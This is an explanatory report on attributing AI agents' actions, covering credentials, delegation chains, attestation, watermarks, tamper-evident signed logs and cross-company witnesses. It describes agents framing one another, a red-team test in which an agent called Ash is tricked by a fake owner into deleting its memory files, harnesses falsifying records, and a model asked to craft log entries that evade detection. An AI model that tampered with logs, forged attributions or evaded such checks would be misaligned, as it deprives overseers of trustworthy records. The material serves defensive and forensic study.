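A key identifies a particular agent only if the operator gave it to a single instance, recorded which one, and kept every other agent from using it. A signature shows only that somebody used the key, so to attribute the signature to that agent, an investigator also has to trust whoever issued the key and whoever runs the machine that holds it.

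### Why agents are hard to count

*How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) describes a hypothetical user who lets an AI assistant speed up a home internet connection. The assistant makes 17 copies of itself, which consult another company's model and send cheap open-source agents to probe nearby routers. Three months later the FBI arrives, because one of the agents used a defence contractor's network without permission. The open-source agents no longer exist. The agent that approved the connection left a name and a build number, but nobody recognises them.

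Ordinary maintenance can cause similar confusion. Suppose the operator in the deleted price table example gives agent B its own key:

- **Copying.** If the operator copies B's whole container to run another task, the copy has the key too, and both can sign as B.
- **Pausing.** A paused B can't act, but its key still works for anyone who can read it.
- **Merging.** If the operator combines the notes of two runs, the resulting agent may sincerely claim work that only one of them did.
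- **New models.** Over a few months B might get a new model, new instructions and new memories, until only its name and key are the same.

Arbel and colleagues divide the problem into "thin" and "thick" identity. Thin identity ties each action to a human principal. Thick identity separates agents into units with stable, coherent goals, so that a penalty can fall on the agent that acted.

They explain the need for thick identity with a story about twins, Anna and Betty. If Anna gets the blame whenever Betty misbehaves, and Betty doesn't care about Anna, punishment won't deter Betty. If each twin is happy as long as either succeeds, Anna may even confess to what Betty did. An AI instance could also confess to what another instance with the same goal did, which is another reason to distrust an agent's confession.

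### Responsibility by key

Arbel and colleagues propose a new kind of company, the "A-corp", which AI agents would run and identifiable humans would own. Whoever holds the company's secret owner key can make contracts and spend its money. The holder can also issue tokens with narrower powers and revoke them later. In the internet example, one copy of the assistant might get a token that lets it inspect network settings but not change them, and another might get a token that lets it spend up to $100.

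A bank dealing with the company would check the token without needing to know which copy had presented it. If something went wrong, investigators would trace the token to the owner key and then to the human owners. The company couldn't escape liability by arguing that an agent had exceeded its authority, because the law would treat anything done with the company's credentials as the company's own act.

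This works well for a victim who wants compensation, but it doesn't identify which instance an operator should shut down. It also makes a stolen key more useful for framing, since the company would get the blame for whatever the thief did. Arbel and colleagues recognise that an agent with the wrong goals could use a company's powers to commit crimes in the company's name. They expect this danger to make the managing agents careful about sharing keys, and they expect careless companies to run out of money. Their prediction is about a market that doesn't exist yet, and it would not help a company that somebody had already framed.

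### Issuing a credential

A credential is a signed statement that a key belongs to a particular agent. Nguyen and Husain (2026), in *Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)*, describe a system of credentials for agents from different organisations, which they tested in a simulation. It works roughly as follows:

1. **The agent gets a pair of keys, one secret and one public.** Its identifier is a hash of the public key, so another agent can't simply choose the same identifier.
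2. **An issuer vouches for it.** Each organisation runs a certificate authority, which signs a certificate for the agent.
3. **The agent signs its requests.** The recipient checks that the signature matches the key in the certificate.
4. **The recipient checks the certificate.** An authority that the recipient accepts must have signed it, and that authority must belong to the organisation named in it. The certificate must also be in date, and nobody must have revoked it.

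The certificate authority is the root of trust, which the agents that improvised signatures during the July attack lacked.

Vouching is the most important step for attribution, because if C can persuade the authority that it is B, C gets a valid certificate in B's name. Nguyen and Husain's experiments do not cover this step. An operator could handle it by having the system that starts each run, rather than the agent, request the certificate.

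The rule that an authority can vouch only for its own organisation also guards against framing, because otherwise a partner company could issue a certificate for one of your agents. Without any of the new checks, the simulated agents refused 75% of attempts to use such a certificate. With the check, the system stopped all of them. It also stopped every attempt to use an expired certificate, up from 54%. However, the prototype stores the expiry date outside the signed part of the certificate, so a real system would need to move it inside to prevent tampering.

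A certificate in this design contains the agent's identifier, organisation and role, but no field for the person whose task the agent is doing. For the deleted file, an investigator would want more:

| What the credential names | Example for agent B | What goes wrong without it |
|---|---|---|
| Instance | The run that started at 09:14 | Four runs of B look the same |
| Model | The exact version | Nobody notices if the model changes |
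| Operator | The company running B | A victim doesn't know whom to contact |
| Principal | The employee who set the task | The operator can't tell whose task led to the deletion |
| Expiry | 11:14 the same day | A copied key still works after the run ends |

*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) recommends credentials that expire, grant only specified powers, and can't pass from one agent to another. It also recommends checking an agent again when its model changes, and tying credentials to one computing environment so that a thief can't use them elsewhere. Agents that keep running after their user logs off need a separate rule on whether their credentials expire, transfer or require fresh approval.

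Another option is to never give the agent the credential. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) describes systems in which a custodian holds the credential, checks what the agent may do, and carries out the operation. C then can't copy B's password from a folder. But the custodian still has to verify that a request came from B, and a faulty or dishonest custodian could attribute C's request to B.

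### When one agent asks another to act

A delegation chain records who authorised whom. Suppose the operator allows A to manage the billing folder until noon, and A asks B to delete the old invoices in it. A signs a statement giving B permission to delete files in the invoice subfolder until 11:00, and attaches its own permission from the operator. B signs the deletion request and attaches both permissions.

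An investigator can then check every signature and confirm that no agent passed on more power than it had. If B deleted `rates.csv`, which wasn't in the invoice subfolder, the chain shows that A's permission didn't cover the deletion. In *NostrAgent*, Larsen and Moghaddam (2026) built a system in which each link must narrow the powers it passes on. Checking takes less than a millisecond and needs no internet connection.

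A chain makes some framing harder, because B can't forge a permission from A without A's key, and A can't easily deny having given one. But a chain records only formal permissions. If C leaves a note saying that `rates.csv` is out of date, and B has permission to delete the file and does so, the chain shows an authorised deletion and nothing about C. It also can't show that B did what A wanted, because a web page or a message could have changed B's plans after A gave permission.

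*The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026) describes a formal proof that a single unverifiable agent in a chain undermines the verification of every agent after it. For example, if C could have used A's key, C could have written the permission that B appeared to get from A, and any permission that B passed on is equally doubtful.

Some proposals tie permission to a single action. In Google's Agent Payments Protocol, the user signs a mandate that includes a hash of the transaction, so an agent can't use the approval for a different purchase. *Provable Authority* (2026) proposes a single-use credential that the system issues after checking the agent's current powers and spending limits. The same approach could require a separate approval for deleting `rates.csv`, though an operator would soon tire of approving every deletion by hand.

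### A false owner in a new channel

Agents also need to identify the people who give them orders. In one *Agents of Chaos* test, a researcher pretended to be the owner of an agent called Ash, which used the chat service Discord. Discord users can change their display names, but each account's user ID stays the same.

The researcher first changed their display name to the owner's in a channel where Ash already knew them. Ash noticed that the user ID was wrong and refused to cooperate. The researcher then opened a private channel under the same false name. Ash could not see the earlier conversation from the new channel, and it accepted the researcher as its owner because of the name and the tone of the messages. It followed orders to delete its memory and settings files, and the researcher was also able to change the agent's name and reassign administrative access.

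Anyone who later read only the display names would have blamed the owner, although the user ID would have shown that the owner wasn't responsible. Ash's memory of the incident would have been poor evidence because Ash had deleted its memory files.

An agent should check a stable identifier every time rather than rely on a name or on what it remembers from another conversation. *Agents of Chaos* suggests putting the owner's user ID in the agent's permanent instructions, but notes that this is harder when an agent works across several services. Ash could also edit its own instructions, so a check in software that the agent can't change would be safer. This was a single test of one agent, so it shows that the failure can happen but not how often.

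### Competing identifiers and unfinished standards

There is no shared way to identify an agent. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) notes that companies selling agent platforms increasingly issue identifiers in their own formats. The main proposals also differ in what they identify.

OAuth, the standard behind many "allow this app to access your account" buttons, gives software limited access to a user's account. OpenID Connect adds information about who the user is, and several proposals extend both to agents. SPIFFE, a standard for cloud computing, identifies a running program instead. Ramil, Al Kafi and colleagues point out in *Who is the 'I' in AI?* (2026) that SPIFFE can verify which container is running but not which model. Their ABCD framework combines a hash of the model, a record of its behaviour, a key, and a link to a responsible human.

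| Proposal | What it identifies | Who vouches for it | Main gap for attribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| OAuth and OpenID Connect extensions | Software acting for a user | The login provider | Runs that share a registration look the same |
| SPIFFE | A running program | The operator's own systems | Doesn't identify the model |
| ATI | A key belonging to an organisation | That organisation's certificate authority | Names no individual principal |
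| NostrAgent | A key that the agent uses consistently | Other agents | Dishonest agents can vouch for each other |
| ABCD | A model, its behaviour, a key and a human | Partly the agent's own key | Copies have the same model hash |
| A-corp | A company that agents run | A public register of owners | Doesn't identify the instance |

Ramil and colleagues prefer identifiers that agents create for themselves, because no central registrar covers all the platforms on which agents appear, copy themselves and vanish. That makes sense when the parties don't know each other. But an operator investigating its own agents already controls which instances exist, so it can issue the identifiers itself and keep a reliable list.

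NIST launched its AI Agent Standards Initiative in early 2026. According to SiliconANGLE (2026), identity and authorisation are a key focus, and NIST also wants to encourage open protocols that work across platforms. Basic questions were still open. In a draft that NIST published for comment in February 2026, Booth and colleagues asked whether an agent's identity should be permanent or last only for one task, and whether to tie it to particular hardware, software or organisations.

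The draft is mostly about adapting existing standards, including OAuth, OpenID Connect and SPIFFE. It leaves agents from untrusted outside sources for later, although a victim would find these hardest to identify.

*Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026), a talk given in November 2026, reports that NIST received over 600 responses. The talk's announcement still describes the project to demonstrate agent identity as "planned", but NIST has published advice in the meantime. *Back to the Future* (Fisher, 2026) draws on the responses and warns that many of the problems have affected identity systems for decades. In September, NIST (2026) finalised guidelines on protecting access tokens from misuse, and in October it published *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026).

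Internet standards for chains of agents are also incomplete. *Attesting Outputs and Delegation Ancestry in Multi-Agent AI Systems* (2026) explains that the web's existing standards for portable credentials cover only a single step of delegation. An auditing architecture proposed at the Internet Engineering Task Force, a standards body, would record each handover. Doug Cossa, an intelligence official, said in August that the US government had no unified way to identify AI agents across agencies, according to PYMNTS's *US Intelligence Chief Calls for Digital IDs for AI Agents* (2026).

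### What attestation adds

If somebody replaces agent B's model but not its key, signatures made with that key remain valid. Attestation is meant to detect this by having hardware or a platform vendor certify what software is running. In the hardware version, a chip computes a digest of the software as it loads and signs the digest with a key from the manufacturer. Whoever receives the signed digest compares it with the digest of the approved software. The recipient must therefore trust the manufacturer, and anyone who extracted the chip's key could fake its reports.

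Nguyen and Husain's experiments show why a valid key isn't enough. When they secretly replaced an agent's model, nothing stopped the agent from acting. Once the system compared the running model with the approved one, it stopped every such attempt. It also stopped every attempt to use an altered system prompt (the agent's standing instructions), up from 27% without the check.

These comparisons ran in the simulation, without special hardware. They show that a check can detect a change if the measurement has not been falsified, but not how well the check would work on a machine that an attacker controls.

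Even reliable attestation leaves several gaps:

- Identical copies produce identical digests, so all four runs of B would pass. Each run also needs its own key, which the attestation must cover.
- The check covers the software that loaded, not what the agent read afterwards. If C's note persuades B to delete `rates.csv`, B is still running exactly the approved software.
- A check can be out of date. Nguyen and Husain's system checks an agent when a request first arrives from outside, but not the other agents that the request reaches later.
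- An operator that uses a model through a vendor's website or programming interface can't measure the model itself, so it has to take the vendor's word for which version answered.

### Can behaviour identify an agent?

Behaviour can help identify a model, but it is poor evidence of which instance acted. A model fingerprint is a pattern in outputs that distinguishes one model from others, such as its typical answers to a set of test questions. Ramil and colleagues propose comparing an agent's performance over time with what its registered model should produce. This could expose a swapped model even if the organisation that issued the agent's credential was compromised. Their proposal still relies on a key to identify the individual agent.

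Even a perfect fingerprint couldn't separate runs of one model, and writing style adds little because runs can copy each other.

A watermark is a pattern that a vendor adds to a model's output. In a common method for text, a secret key determines which words the model slightly favours, and a detector with the key counts how often those words appear. This takes a fair amount of text, so it would work on a long report but not on a command to delete one file. Every run using the same watermark key also leaves the same pattern.

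A vendor could give each customer, or even each run, a different watermark key. The watermark would then show which customer or run generated the text, but not who used it. If C copies a paragraph by B into a malicious commit message, the paragraph carries B's genuine watermark. People can also forge watermarks, as Bengio and colleagues warn.

An agent can therefore use a watermark to frame another agent, especially if investigators trust the watermark because its detector rarely makes mistakes. A low error rate makes an accidental match unlikely, but someone could still have planted the match, as with the forged Rich header in Olympic Destroyer.

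The operator can still use the watermark to decide which records to ask for. The vendor's call records may show which account requested the text, and when. If C's account requested text from B's model shortly before the commit, the operator may have reason to suspect C, even though the watermark seemed to incriminate B.

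## What can a signed log prove?

A signed log can prove whose key signed an entry and that nobody has changed the entry since. It can't prove that the entry was true or that the log contains everything that happened. If agent C can write to the log, or can use agent B's key, C can frame B with entries that pass every check.

### Chaining the entries together

Suppose the operator in the deleted price table example keeps a plain text file listing what each agent did. C deletes `rates.csv`, opens the log and replaces its own name with B's. The deletion is now listed under B's name, and an investigator reading the log can't tell that anyone changed it.

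A hash chain makes such changes visible. The logging software stores a digest with each entry, which it calculates from the entry and the digest before it:

$$h_i = H(h_{i-1}, \text{entry}_i)$$

Here $H$ is a hash function and $h_0$ is a fixed starting value. Each digest therefore depends on all the earlier entries. The table shows a log of three entries with invented three-character digests (real ones are much longer).

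| Entry | Stored digest | Correct digest if C changes entry 2 to "B deletes `rates.csv`" |
|---|---|---|
| 1. A edits `invoice.py` | 7c1 | 7c1 |
| 2. C deletes `rates.csv` | e40 | 2fa |
| 3. B runs the tests | 59b | d83 |

An investigator who recalculates the digests will find the first mismatch at entry 2. If C also replaces e40 with 2fa, the mismatch moves to entry 3, because 59b depended on e40. To hide the edit, C has to replace every digest from entry 2 to the end.

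This is easy if C can write to the whole log, since anyone can calculate a hash. The rebuilt chain is consistent, so only someone who had kept the old final digest, 59b, would notice the change. *aiAuthZ* (2026), a system that checks and logs agents' tool calls on a separate machine, therefore lets the operator copy the latest digest to outside storage that nobody can overwrite.

Signatures make rebuilding harder. If the logging software signs each digest with a key that C can't use, C can calculate new digests but can't sign them.

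C can still delete entries from the end of the log, because the remaining entries and their signatures stay valid. Nguyen and Husain found this weakness in their own signed log. The log exposed every changed entry in a short test but not such deletions, because nothing recorded how long it should be. The gap is serious, since an agent that has just done something wrong will usually want to remove the latest entry.

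One solution is to sign a closing entry, so that a shortened log is obviously incomplete without it. Another is a signed "heartbeat", a message that the recorder sends at regular intervals. *Agent Authenticator* (2026) describes a component that holds agents' credentials and signs their requests. It uses a heartbeat so that stopping it leaves a detectable gap.

### Erasing old keys

An intruder who takes over the logging machine may get the signing key too, and could then rebuild the whole log with valid signatures. In 1998 Schneier and Kelsey, in *Cryptographic Support for Secure Logs on Untrusted Machines*, described a way to protect the entries made before the break-in:

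1. The logging machine shares a secret key, $A_0$, with a trusted machine elsewhere.
2. For each entry $j$, the logging machine uses the current key, $A_j$, to calculate a code from the latest digest in the hash chain. Nobody can calculate the right code without that key.
3. It then hashes the key to get the next one, $A_{j+1} = H(A_j)$, and permanently erases the old key.
4. The trusted machine knows $A_0$, so it can recalculate all the keys and check all the codes.

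Suppose C breaks in just after the machine has finished entry 1,000. C finds key $A_{1001}$ but can't work backwards from it to $A_{500}$, so C can't forge a replacement for entry 500. C could delete old entries, but the trusted machine would detect that they were missing. Cryptography can't prevent deletion, so Schneier and Kelsey recommend a physical safeguard, such as a write-once disc or a paper printout.

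After the break-in, C controls what the machine logs. If C breaks in at 9:00 and deletes `rates.csv` at 9:31, this method does not protect the record of the deletion, but it may still preserve evidence of how C got in. An investigator therefore has to estimate when the break-in happened before deciding which entries to trust.

The trusted machine can also forge any entry, because it knows $A_0$. An operator who runs both machines could use this to frame its own agents. Later schemes use public-key signatures instead, so people can check a log without holding a secret that would let them forge it.

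Schneier and Kelsey point out that none of this is necessary if the logging machine has a fast, reliable connection to the trusted one, since it can send each entry there immediately. Operators who run agents in a data centre usually have such a connection, so for them erasing keys is mainly a backup for when the connection fails.

### Proving that one entry is in the log

To check one entry in a hash chain against the final digest, an investigator needs all the entries or digests after it. A Merkle tree makes this check much quicker. transparency.dev's *Verifiable data structures* explains the idea with a log of four records. The logging software hashes each record, then hashes the results in pairs until a single digest is left.

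To prove that record 1 is in this log, the log's owner supplies the digest of record 2 and the combined digest of records 3 and 4. The investigator hashes record 1, combines the result with the digest of record 2, and combines that with the digest for records 3 and 4. If the final result matches the top digest, record 1 is in the log.

Doubling the log adds only one digest to the proof. A tree with 20 levels of pairs holds $2^{20}$ entries, or about a million, so proving that one of them is in the log takes 20 digests. In *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging*, Crosby and Wallach (2009) tested a similar tree on 80 million events. Each proof took about 3 KB, whereas a hash chain might have needed 800 MB.

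An outside investigator can therefore check the entry for the deletion without seeing a million other entries, some of which may contain customers' private data. But the proof only shows that this entry is in the log, so it doesn't rule out that another agent also tried to delete the file.

Crosby and Wallach also describe a proof that a log has only grown. Suppose an investigator saved the top digest on Monday, when the log had three entries, and gets a new one on Friday, when it has seven. The log's owner must supply a set of digests from which the investigator can recalculate both top digests. If somebody changed entry 2 between Monday and Friday, the owner can't supply them.

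All this depends on somebody saving Monday's digest and asking for the proof. Crosby and Wallach emphasise that tampering goes undetected if nobody audits the log. Keeping a signed log takes little computing time. Nguyen and Husain's software needed about 24 microseconds to add a signed entry to its hash chain, while a call to an AI model usually takes seconds.

### What agent nonrepudiation requires

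Keita and Homan define a version of non-repudiation for agents. The operator first designates which actions the log must cover, such as file changes, tool calls and messages. For each of these actions, the log must bind together the agent's identity, the action's content and its position in the order of events. After the session, nobody, including the agent and its operator, should be able to change any of these without a checker finding the altered entry.

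| What the log binds | Example | What it rules out |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | Agent B | Reassigning the deletion to C |
| Content | Delete `rates.csv` | Claiming that B deleted a different file |
| Position | After C wrote its note | Claiming that B acted before C wrote the note |

The note's position in the log matters because C's note looks like a cause of the deletion only if it came first. If C could move the note to after the deletion, it would look like a harmless comment. However, actions that happen at the same time may have no definite order in the log, so the log won't always show which came first.

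When an agent starts a sub-agent, the log entry also identifies the sub-agent. If B starts two sub-agents and one of them deletes the file, nobody can later make that sub-agent look like one of C's.

A signed log preserves whatever the recorder wrote, including its mistakes. If agents A, B and C share an account and the recorder wrongly attributes C's deletion to B, the log will protect that false entry as well as it would a correct one.

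The guarantee also applies only after the session ends. In the construction that Keita and Homan describe, a server that sees only digests signs the start of the log and the final digest. An intruder who could rewrite the log before the server signed the final digest could rebuild the chain and get a valid signature on the false version.

Keita and Homan also require completeness, which means no designated action can take effect before the system has logged it. Telling an agent to log its own actions isn't enough, because a faulty or compromised agent could act and skip the entry. In the example, the recorder would have to log B's request before allowing the deletion, then log the result afterwards, since the first entry can't show whether the deletion worked.

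### Who should hold the signing key

In the Chinese identity system that He and colleagues describe, agents can sign actions with their own keys. If C can't access B's key, C can't sign as B. But B can sign a false account of its own actions or sign nothing, and anyone who takes over B's machine can use the key.

*InterSAGE* (Zou, Guo and colleagues, 2026) proposes keeping each agent's key in a protected component called the kernel. The agent can request a signature from the kernel but can't read the key. Each entry contains the agent's identifier, the action and its result, the time and the digest of the previous entry. Somebody who takes over B's model with malicious instructions therefore can't copy B's key or alter its past entries.

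Zou and colleagues conclude that a valid signature proves the named agent performed the recorded action. This seems too strong if the kernel signs descriptions supplied by the agent, because a compromised agent could submit a false one. Elsewhere they claim only that the log is reliable up to the moment of the breach. They present InterSAGE as a design and leave performance tests to later papers.

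In Nguyen and Husain's system, Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI), an organisation signs its log with its own key. An agent can't forge an entry without that key, but Nguyen and Husain acknowledge that whoever has it could create a false history with valid signatures. Each entry identifies the agent that made a request, which may belong to another company. A company could therefore forge an entry that blames a partner's agent for a request the agent never made. The partner's best defence would be to demand the original request, which the agent would have had to sign with its own key.

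| Who holds the key | Who could forge an entry | Who could omit an entry | Whom they could frame |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent | The agent, anyone with its key, or whoever controls its machine | The agent, or whoever controls its machine | The agent that owns the key |
| A separate kernel (InterSAGE) | Whoever controls the kernel, and perhaps an agent describing its own actions | Whoever controls the kernel, or an agent that gets around it | Any agent whose key is in the kernel |
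| The organisation (ATI) | Anyone with the organisation's key | Whoever controls the recorder, or an agent that gets around it | Any agent, including a partner's |

If agents don't hold their own signing keys, fewer parties can frame anyone, but each party that does hold a key can frame more agents. An operator who mainly worries about agent C framing agent B should prefer a key held by a kernel or an organisation. Neither option helps an outsider who distrusts the operator much. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) makes the same point about append-only logs, which the operator still controls.

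Most existing products have this weakness. *Notarized Agents* (Figuera, 2026) surveys seven systems that produce signed receipts for agents' actions. In six of them, the signer is the agent itself or software on the operator's side. In the seventh, Signet, the service that receives the agent's request also signs a receipt.

### What a valid signature leaves open

Keita and Homan put the chance of a false record passing verification at practically zero, but that figure covers only the chance of someone breaking the signature or the hash function. Someone who steals the key can sign a false record without breaking either. Suppose the operator thinks that, if another agent deleted the file, there is a 2% chance that it would have signed the deletion with B's key. B's signature then has a likelihood ratio of at most 50 (1/0.02), however strong the cryptography is.

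Special hardware can make keys harder to steal, and an operator can revoke a stolen key once it discovers the theft. But the thief can still sign an entry and give it an earlier date. Figuera suggests judging each signature by the time it reached a public log rather than the date inside it. This requires the software to send every record to the public log promptly, because an honest record that arrives after the theft looks just like a forgery.

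Someone could also forge signatures without stealing a key if the cryptography is weak. In December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI announced that they had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet (Anthropic, 2026). They did not name the algorithms, so operators can't tell from the announcement whether their logs' signatures are at risk.

The weaknesses do not affect the US standards for post-quantum cryptography, which aims to resist quantum computers. An operator could protect an old log by signing its final digest again with one of these newer methods. The operator would have to do this before anyone could forge the old signatures, because a later signature could not rule out that the log had already been forged.

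Even a signature that B made with its own key doesn't show that anyone intended the result. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) distinguishes proof that a key holder signed from proof that a human understood and intended the specific action, and argues that more cryptography can't provide the latter. A person could approve each important action, but that takes time and attention. Formal methods could show that an action was within the original instructions, but this would be hard for an instruction as vague as "tidy up the billing folder". If C tricked B into deleting the file, investigators also need to know what B had read.

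A signed log can also contain a lie. If C writes in the shared notes that B deleted the file, a signature can prove that C wrote this but not that B deleted the file. Reid and colleagues similarly note that when a company signs a record of its agents' actions, it commits itself to the record's accuracy without proving that the actions happened.

The whole record can be false if someone controls the software that runs the agent. *A Challenge-Nonce Freshness Gap in Project Veraison's TPM Reference Schemes* (2026) proposes extending attestation to the record by including a digest of the outcome in the report that a security chip signs. That requires suitable hardware, and the operator still has to trust the software that gives the chip the digest.

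Actions that bypass the recorder are a bigger problem, because the log contains no trace of them. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026), a design for tamper-evident agent logs, explicitly excludes completeness from its goals. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026) describes an invented case in which an agent's signed log passes every check and lists three emails, but the company's mail gateway recorded four from the same account. The agent may have sent the fourth without logging it, the log may have lost the entry, or a person may have used the account.

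Zhao also proves that signatures can't solve this problem. Suppose the agent either sent only approved emails, or also sent an unapproved one and left it out of the log. The log and its signatures are identical in both cases, so nobody can tell from the log which one happened.

A genuine entry can therefore be good evidence that B deleted the file, but the lack of an entry for C is poor evidence that C did nothing. The remedy is to make the recorder the only route to important services, such as the code host or the mail server, but then agents can't use those services whenever the recorder breaks down.

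Legal requirements to keep logs may not fix this. Article 12 of the EU AI Act will require high-risk AI systems to be able to log events automatically, from December 2027 for some uses and August 2028 for AI in certain products. But Zhao observes that the article doesn't specify which records would settle a particular claim, or who should write them.

Whoever runs a log can also keep two versions of it. The operator could show its insurer a log in which B deleted the file and show B's supplier one in which C did, both with valid signatures. But if the insurer and the supplier compare the top digests, they will discover the deception, and the signatures on both versions will be strong evidence against the operator.

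This only works if recipients can exchange digests and at least one honest auditor checks them. *Agent Authenticator* makes this easier by attaching the latest digest to each request it signs, so every service the agents use gets a copy. Independent witnesses can also compare digests when the parties don't trust each other.

### Why agents must not be able to write to the log

An agent's record usually comes from its harness, the software that runs the model in a loop and calls tools for it. *Hearsay* (Dai, Yang and colleagues, 2026) examined 16 agent frameworks and found none that kept a record an outsider could check without trusting the harness. Thirteen had nothing of the kind, and the other three had only a log that the harness wrote.

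Dai and colleagues tested whether a hash chain would help by adding one to a coding harness and making the harness falsify its records. In 14 runs the harness left out a reply from the model, and in another 14 it added a sentence the model had not written. The hash chain passed verification in all 28 runs because the harness had calculated the digests from the false records.

They also kept a second record, outside the harness, of every message to and from the model, every program that started and every file that changed. Comparing the two records exposed all 28 falsehoods, because omitted events appeared only in the outside record and invented ones only in the harness's.

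In a stricter test, Dai and colleagues fixed the comparison rules before rerunning their tasks with a different company's model. The comparison detected 64 of 66 altered records and wrongly flagged none of 84 unaltered ones. With only 84 unaltered records, the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 3.5%, so an alarm has a likelihood ratio of at least about 27.

People and AI models did much worse without the second record. In an earlier set of runs, the AI model that was best of three at telling altered records from unaltered ones flagged 49% of the altered records and 5% of the unaltered ones, a likelihood ratio of about 10. Groups of three people, deciding by majority, flagged 37% and 10%, a ratio of about 3.7. The comparison is rough because the stricter test used different records, but reading a record carefully is clearly much less reliable than checking it against a second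 one.

The second record also revealed unintentional gaps in the records kept by SWE-agent, a widely used coding harness. SWE-agent rejects a reply if the model tries to use several tools at once, and it saves neither the reply nor the rejection. This happened in 19 of 28 runs. An investigator who learned that such a reply was missing might easily suspect the agent of concealing it.

Dai and colleagues then gave an AI model the comparison rules and asked it to add false passages that would escape detection. The rules caught all 65 passages with new wording but missed all 35 that repeated a genuine sentence from the same record, because they checked only whether the sentence appeared in the outside record, not how often. A stricter version caught all 50 attempts in the next round but also flagged 2 of 21 unaltered records from one harness.

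What the second record covers also matters. In another experiment, a program changed failed test results to passes before either the model or the harness saw them, so the outside record of the model's messages contained the same false results. But the record of programs that had run included each test's exit code, which exposed the falsification in all 11 runs in which a test had failed.

The second record is useful only if the agents can't change it. Dai and colleagues didn't let the harness write to it, and in the stricter test they blocked every network connection that didn't pass through the recorder. Agents with administrator access to the recorder could have altered both records so that they still agreed. Agents in the July 2026 attack gained administrator access to other systems.

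An operator can apply the same principle to the deleted file, but some actions are easier to record independently than others. A component like *Agent Authenticator* can record a pushed commit directly because pushing requires a credential. It has to rely on the harness's report of a local file deletion, which requires no credential, and it labels that entry as reported by the harness. For better evidence of the deletion, the operator needs a recorder in the operating system, outside the agent's container.

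Dai and colleagues tested agents individually, on tasks of at most seven minutes, so they didn't test whether one agent could frame another. If A, B and C ran in one container, a list of programs run might show that somebody deleted `rates.csv` without showing which agent did it. Giving each agent its own container would let the recorder tell them apart. The storage requirement is modest, since the outside record needed to be only slightly larger than the records it checked, although the version Dai and colleagues stored was 2.8 times as large.

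This arrangement protects the log from agents but not from the operator, who controls the recorder. The model vendor may keep its own copy of each request and reply, which would provide a partial check on the operator. Dai and colleagues retrieved the vendor's copies of all 708 model calls in the stricter test, and the copies matched the outside record exactly. Such copies could expose an operator who rewrote the messages to blame B, but the vendor has no record of what happened to the files.

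## How can organisations that distrust each other share evidence?

If two companies exchange signed receipts for every message between their agents, neither can easily lie about what the agents told each other. If they also let others check their logs, a company that changes or hides its records will usually be caught. These methods provide much weaker evidence of what an agent did inside its own company's systems, and sharing the records can expose trade secrets and customers' data.

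Suppose agent B in the deleted price table example works for a shop, and agent D works for the shop's supplier. D sends B price changes, which B enters in `rates.csv`. One day B deletes the whole file. In the shop's log, D told B to delete it, but in the supplier's log, D asked B to delete one outdated price. Each company controls its own log, so either could have changed the message to blame the other.

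If D had signed the message, the shop could settle the message's wording by producing the original. But the shop could still hide a second message in which D corrected the first, and the supplier couldn't prove that B had received the correction.

### Receipts, witnesses and replay

Haeberlen, Kouznetsov and Druschel (2007), in *PeerReview*, described a system for this problem long before AI agents existed. It covers networks of computers, or "nodes", whose owners may not trust each other. Each node has a signing key tied to its identity and keeps a hash-chained log of everything it sends and receives. If B and D were nodes, it would work like this:

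1. D logs its message, then sends it to B with a signature on the latest digest of D's log. The signature commits D to that entry and to every entry before it.
2. B checks the signature, logs the message together with it, and returns a signed digest of its own log as a receipt. B can't log a message that D never sent, because the entry would lack D's signature.
3. B passes D's signed digest to D's witnesses, which are other nodes with the job of checking D. The witnesses ask D for its log and check that all the digests D has signed fit into one chain. If D kept one log for B and a different one for another customer, they won't fit.
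4. A witness starts a reference copy of D's software from a saved state, feeds it the inputs in D's log, and compares the results with the outputs in the log. A difference shows that D did not behave as its software should.
5. If D ignores a message or refuses to hand over its log, the witnesses repeat the request. Other nodes treat D as suspect until it answers, and can refuse to deal with it.

The first two steps would settle the dispute over the wording, because the shop's log would have to contain D's signature on the real message. The receipt would also stop the shop from hiding D's correction.

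In one test, Haeberlen and colleagues made three nodes in an email network falsely report that a stored item did not exist. The other nodes exposed each one after its first false answer.

### Two guarantees and their limits

PeerReview's first guarantee is that it eventually ties every observable fault to a faulty node. A fault is observable if it affects an honest node, directly or through a chain of messages. The faulty node it identifies may be an accomplice that passed the problem on rather than the node that started it.

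The second guarantee is that no correct node will ever find proof against another correct node, and that a correct node can clear itself of suspicion by answering. This is a form of non-frameability, and it holds as long as nobody can forge or steal the correct node's key.

The first guarantee requires at least one honest party among each node and its witnesses. Without one, the system may miss faults, but it still won't blame a correct node. Suppose a network has 100 nodes, a tenth of them are dishonest, and each node gets five random witnesses. The chance that all five of a node's witnesses are dishonest is about 0.1⁵, or one in 100,000, so the chance that this happens to at least one of the 100 nodes is about one in a thousand. This calculation assumes witnesses fail independently, which may not be true if they all run the same AI model.

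Witnesses also add traffic and computation. With five witnesses per node, each node's traffic in the email network rose from 18 to 80.5 kilobits per second. With two witnesses per server, a file server could handle only about a third as many requests, because each server also had to repeat the work of two others.

Like any signed log, PeerReview can't check claims about the outside world. Haeberlen and colleagues give the example of a weather station that reports a light breeze as a gale. Two companies that collude can also hide messages that their agents send each other.

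### Replaying a language model

Step 4 assumes that correct software always produces the same outputs from the same inputs. Language models usually don't, because they choose each word partly at random. Fixing the seed (the starting value for the random choices) doesn't fully solve this. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) found that outputs can vary even when the model always picks the most probable word. Computers round numbers, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total, which can change which word is most probable. According to *Causal Agent Replay* (2026), a vendor's calculations also depend on how many requests it is processing together.

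A witness that treated every difference as proof of a fault would blame honest companies. If rounding changed 5% of honest replies, a run of 100 replies would contain at least one difference 99% of the time.

One solution is to treat the model's replies as inputs to the replay. *The Log is the Agent* (2026) describes a system that stores each reply under a hash of the full request and supplies the stored reply during replay. This makes the replay exact, but it tests only the software around the model. If the supplier had invented a reply and logged it as the model's, the replay would not reveal this. If the model vendor kept its own copy of the real reply, comparing the two could expose the invented one.

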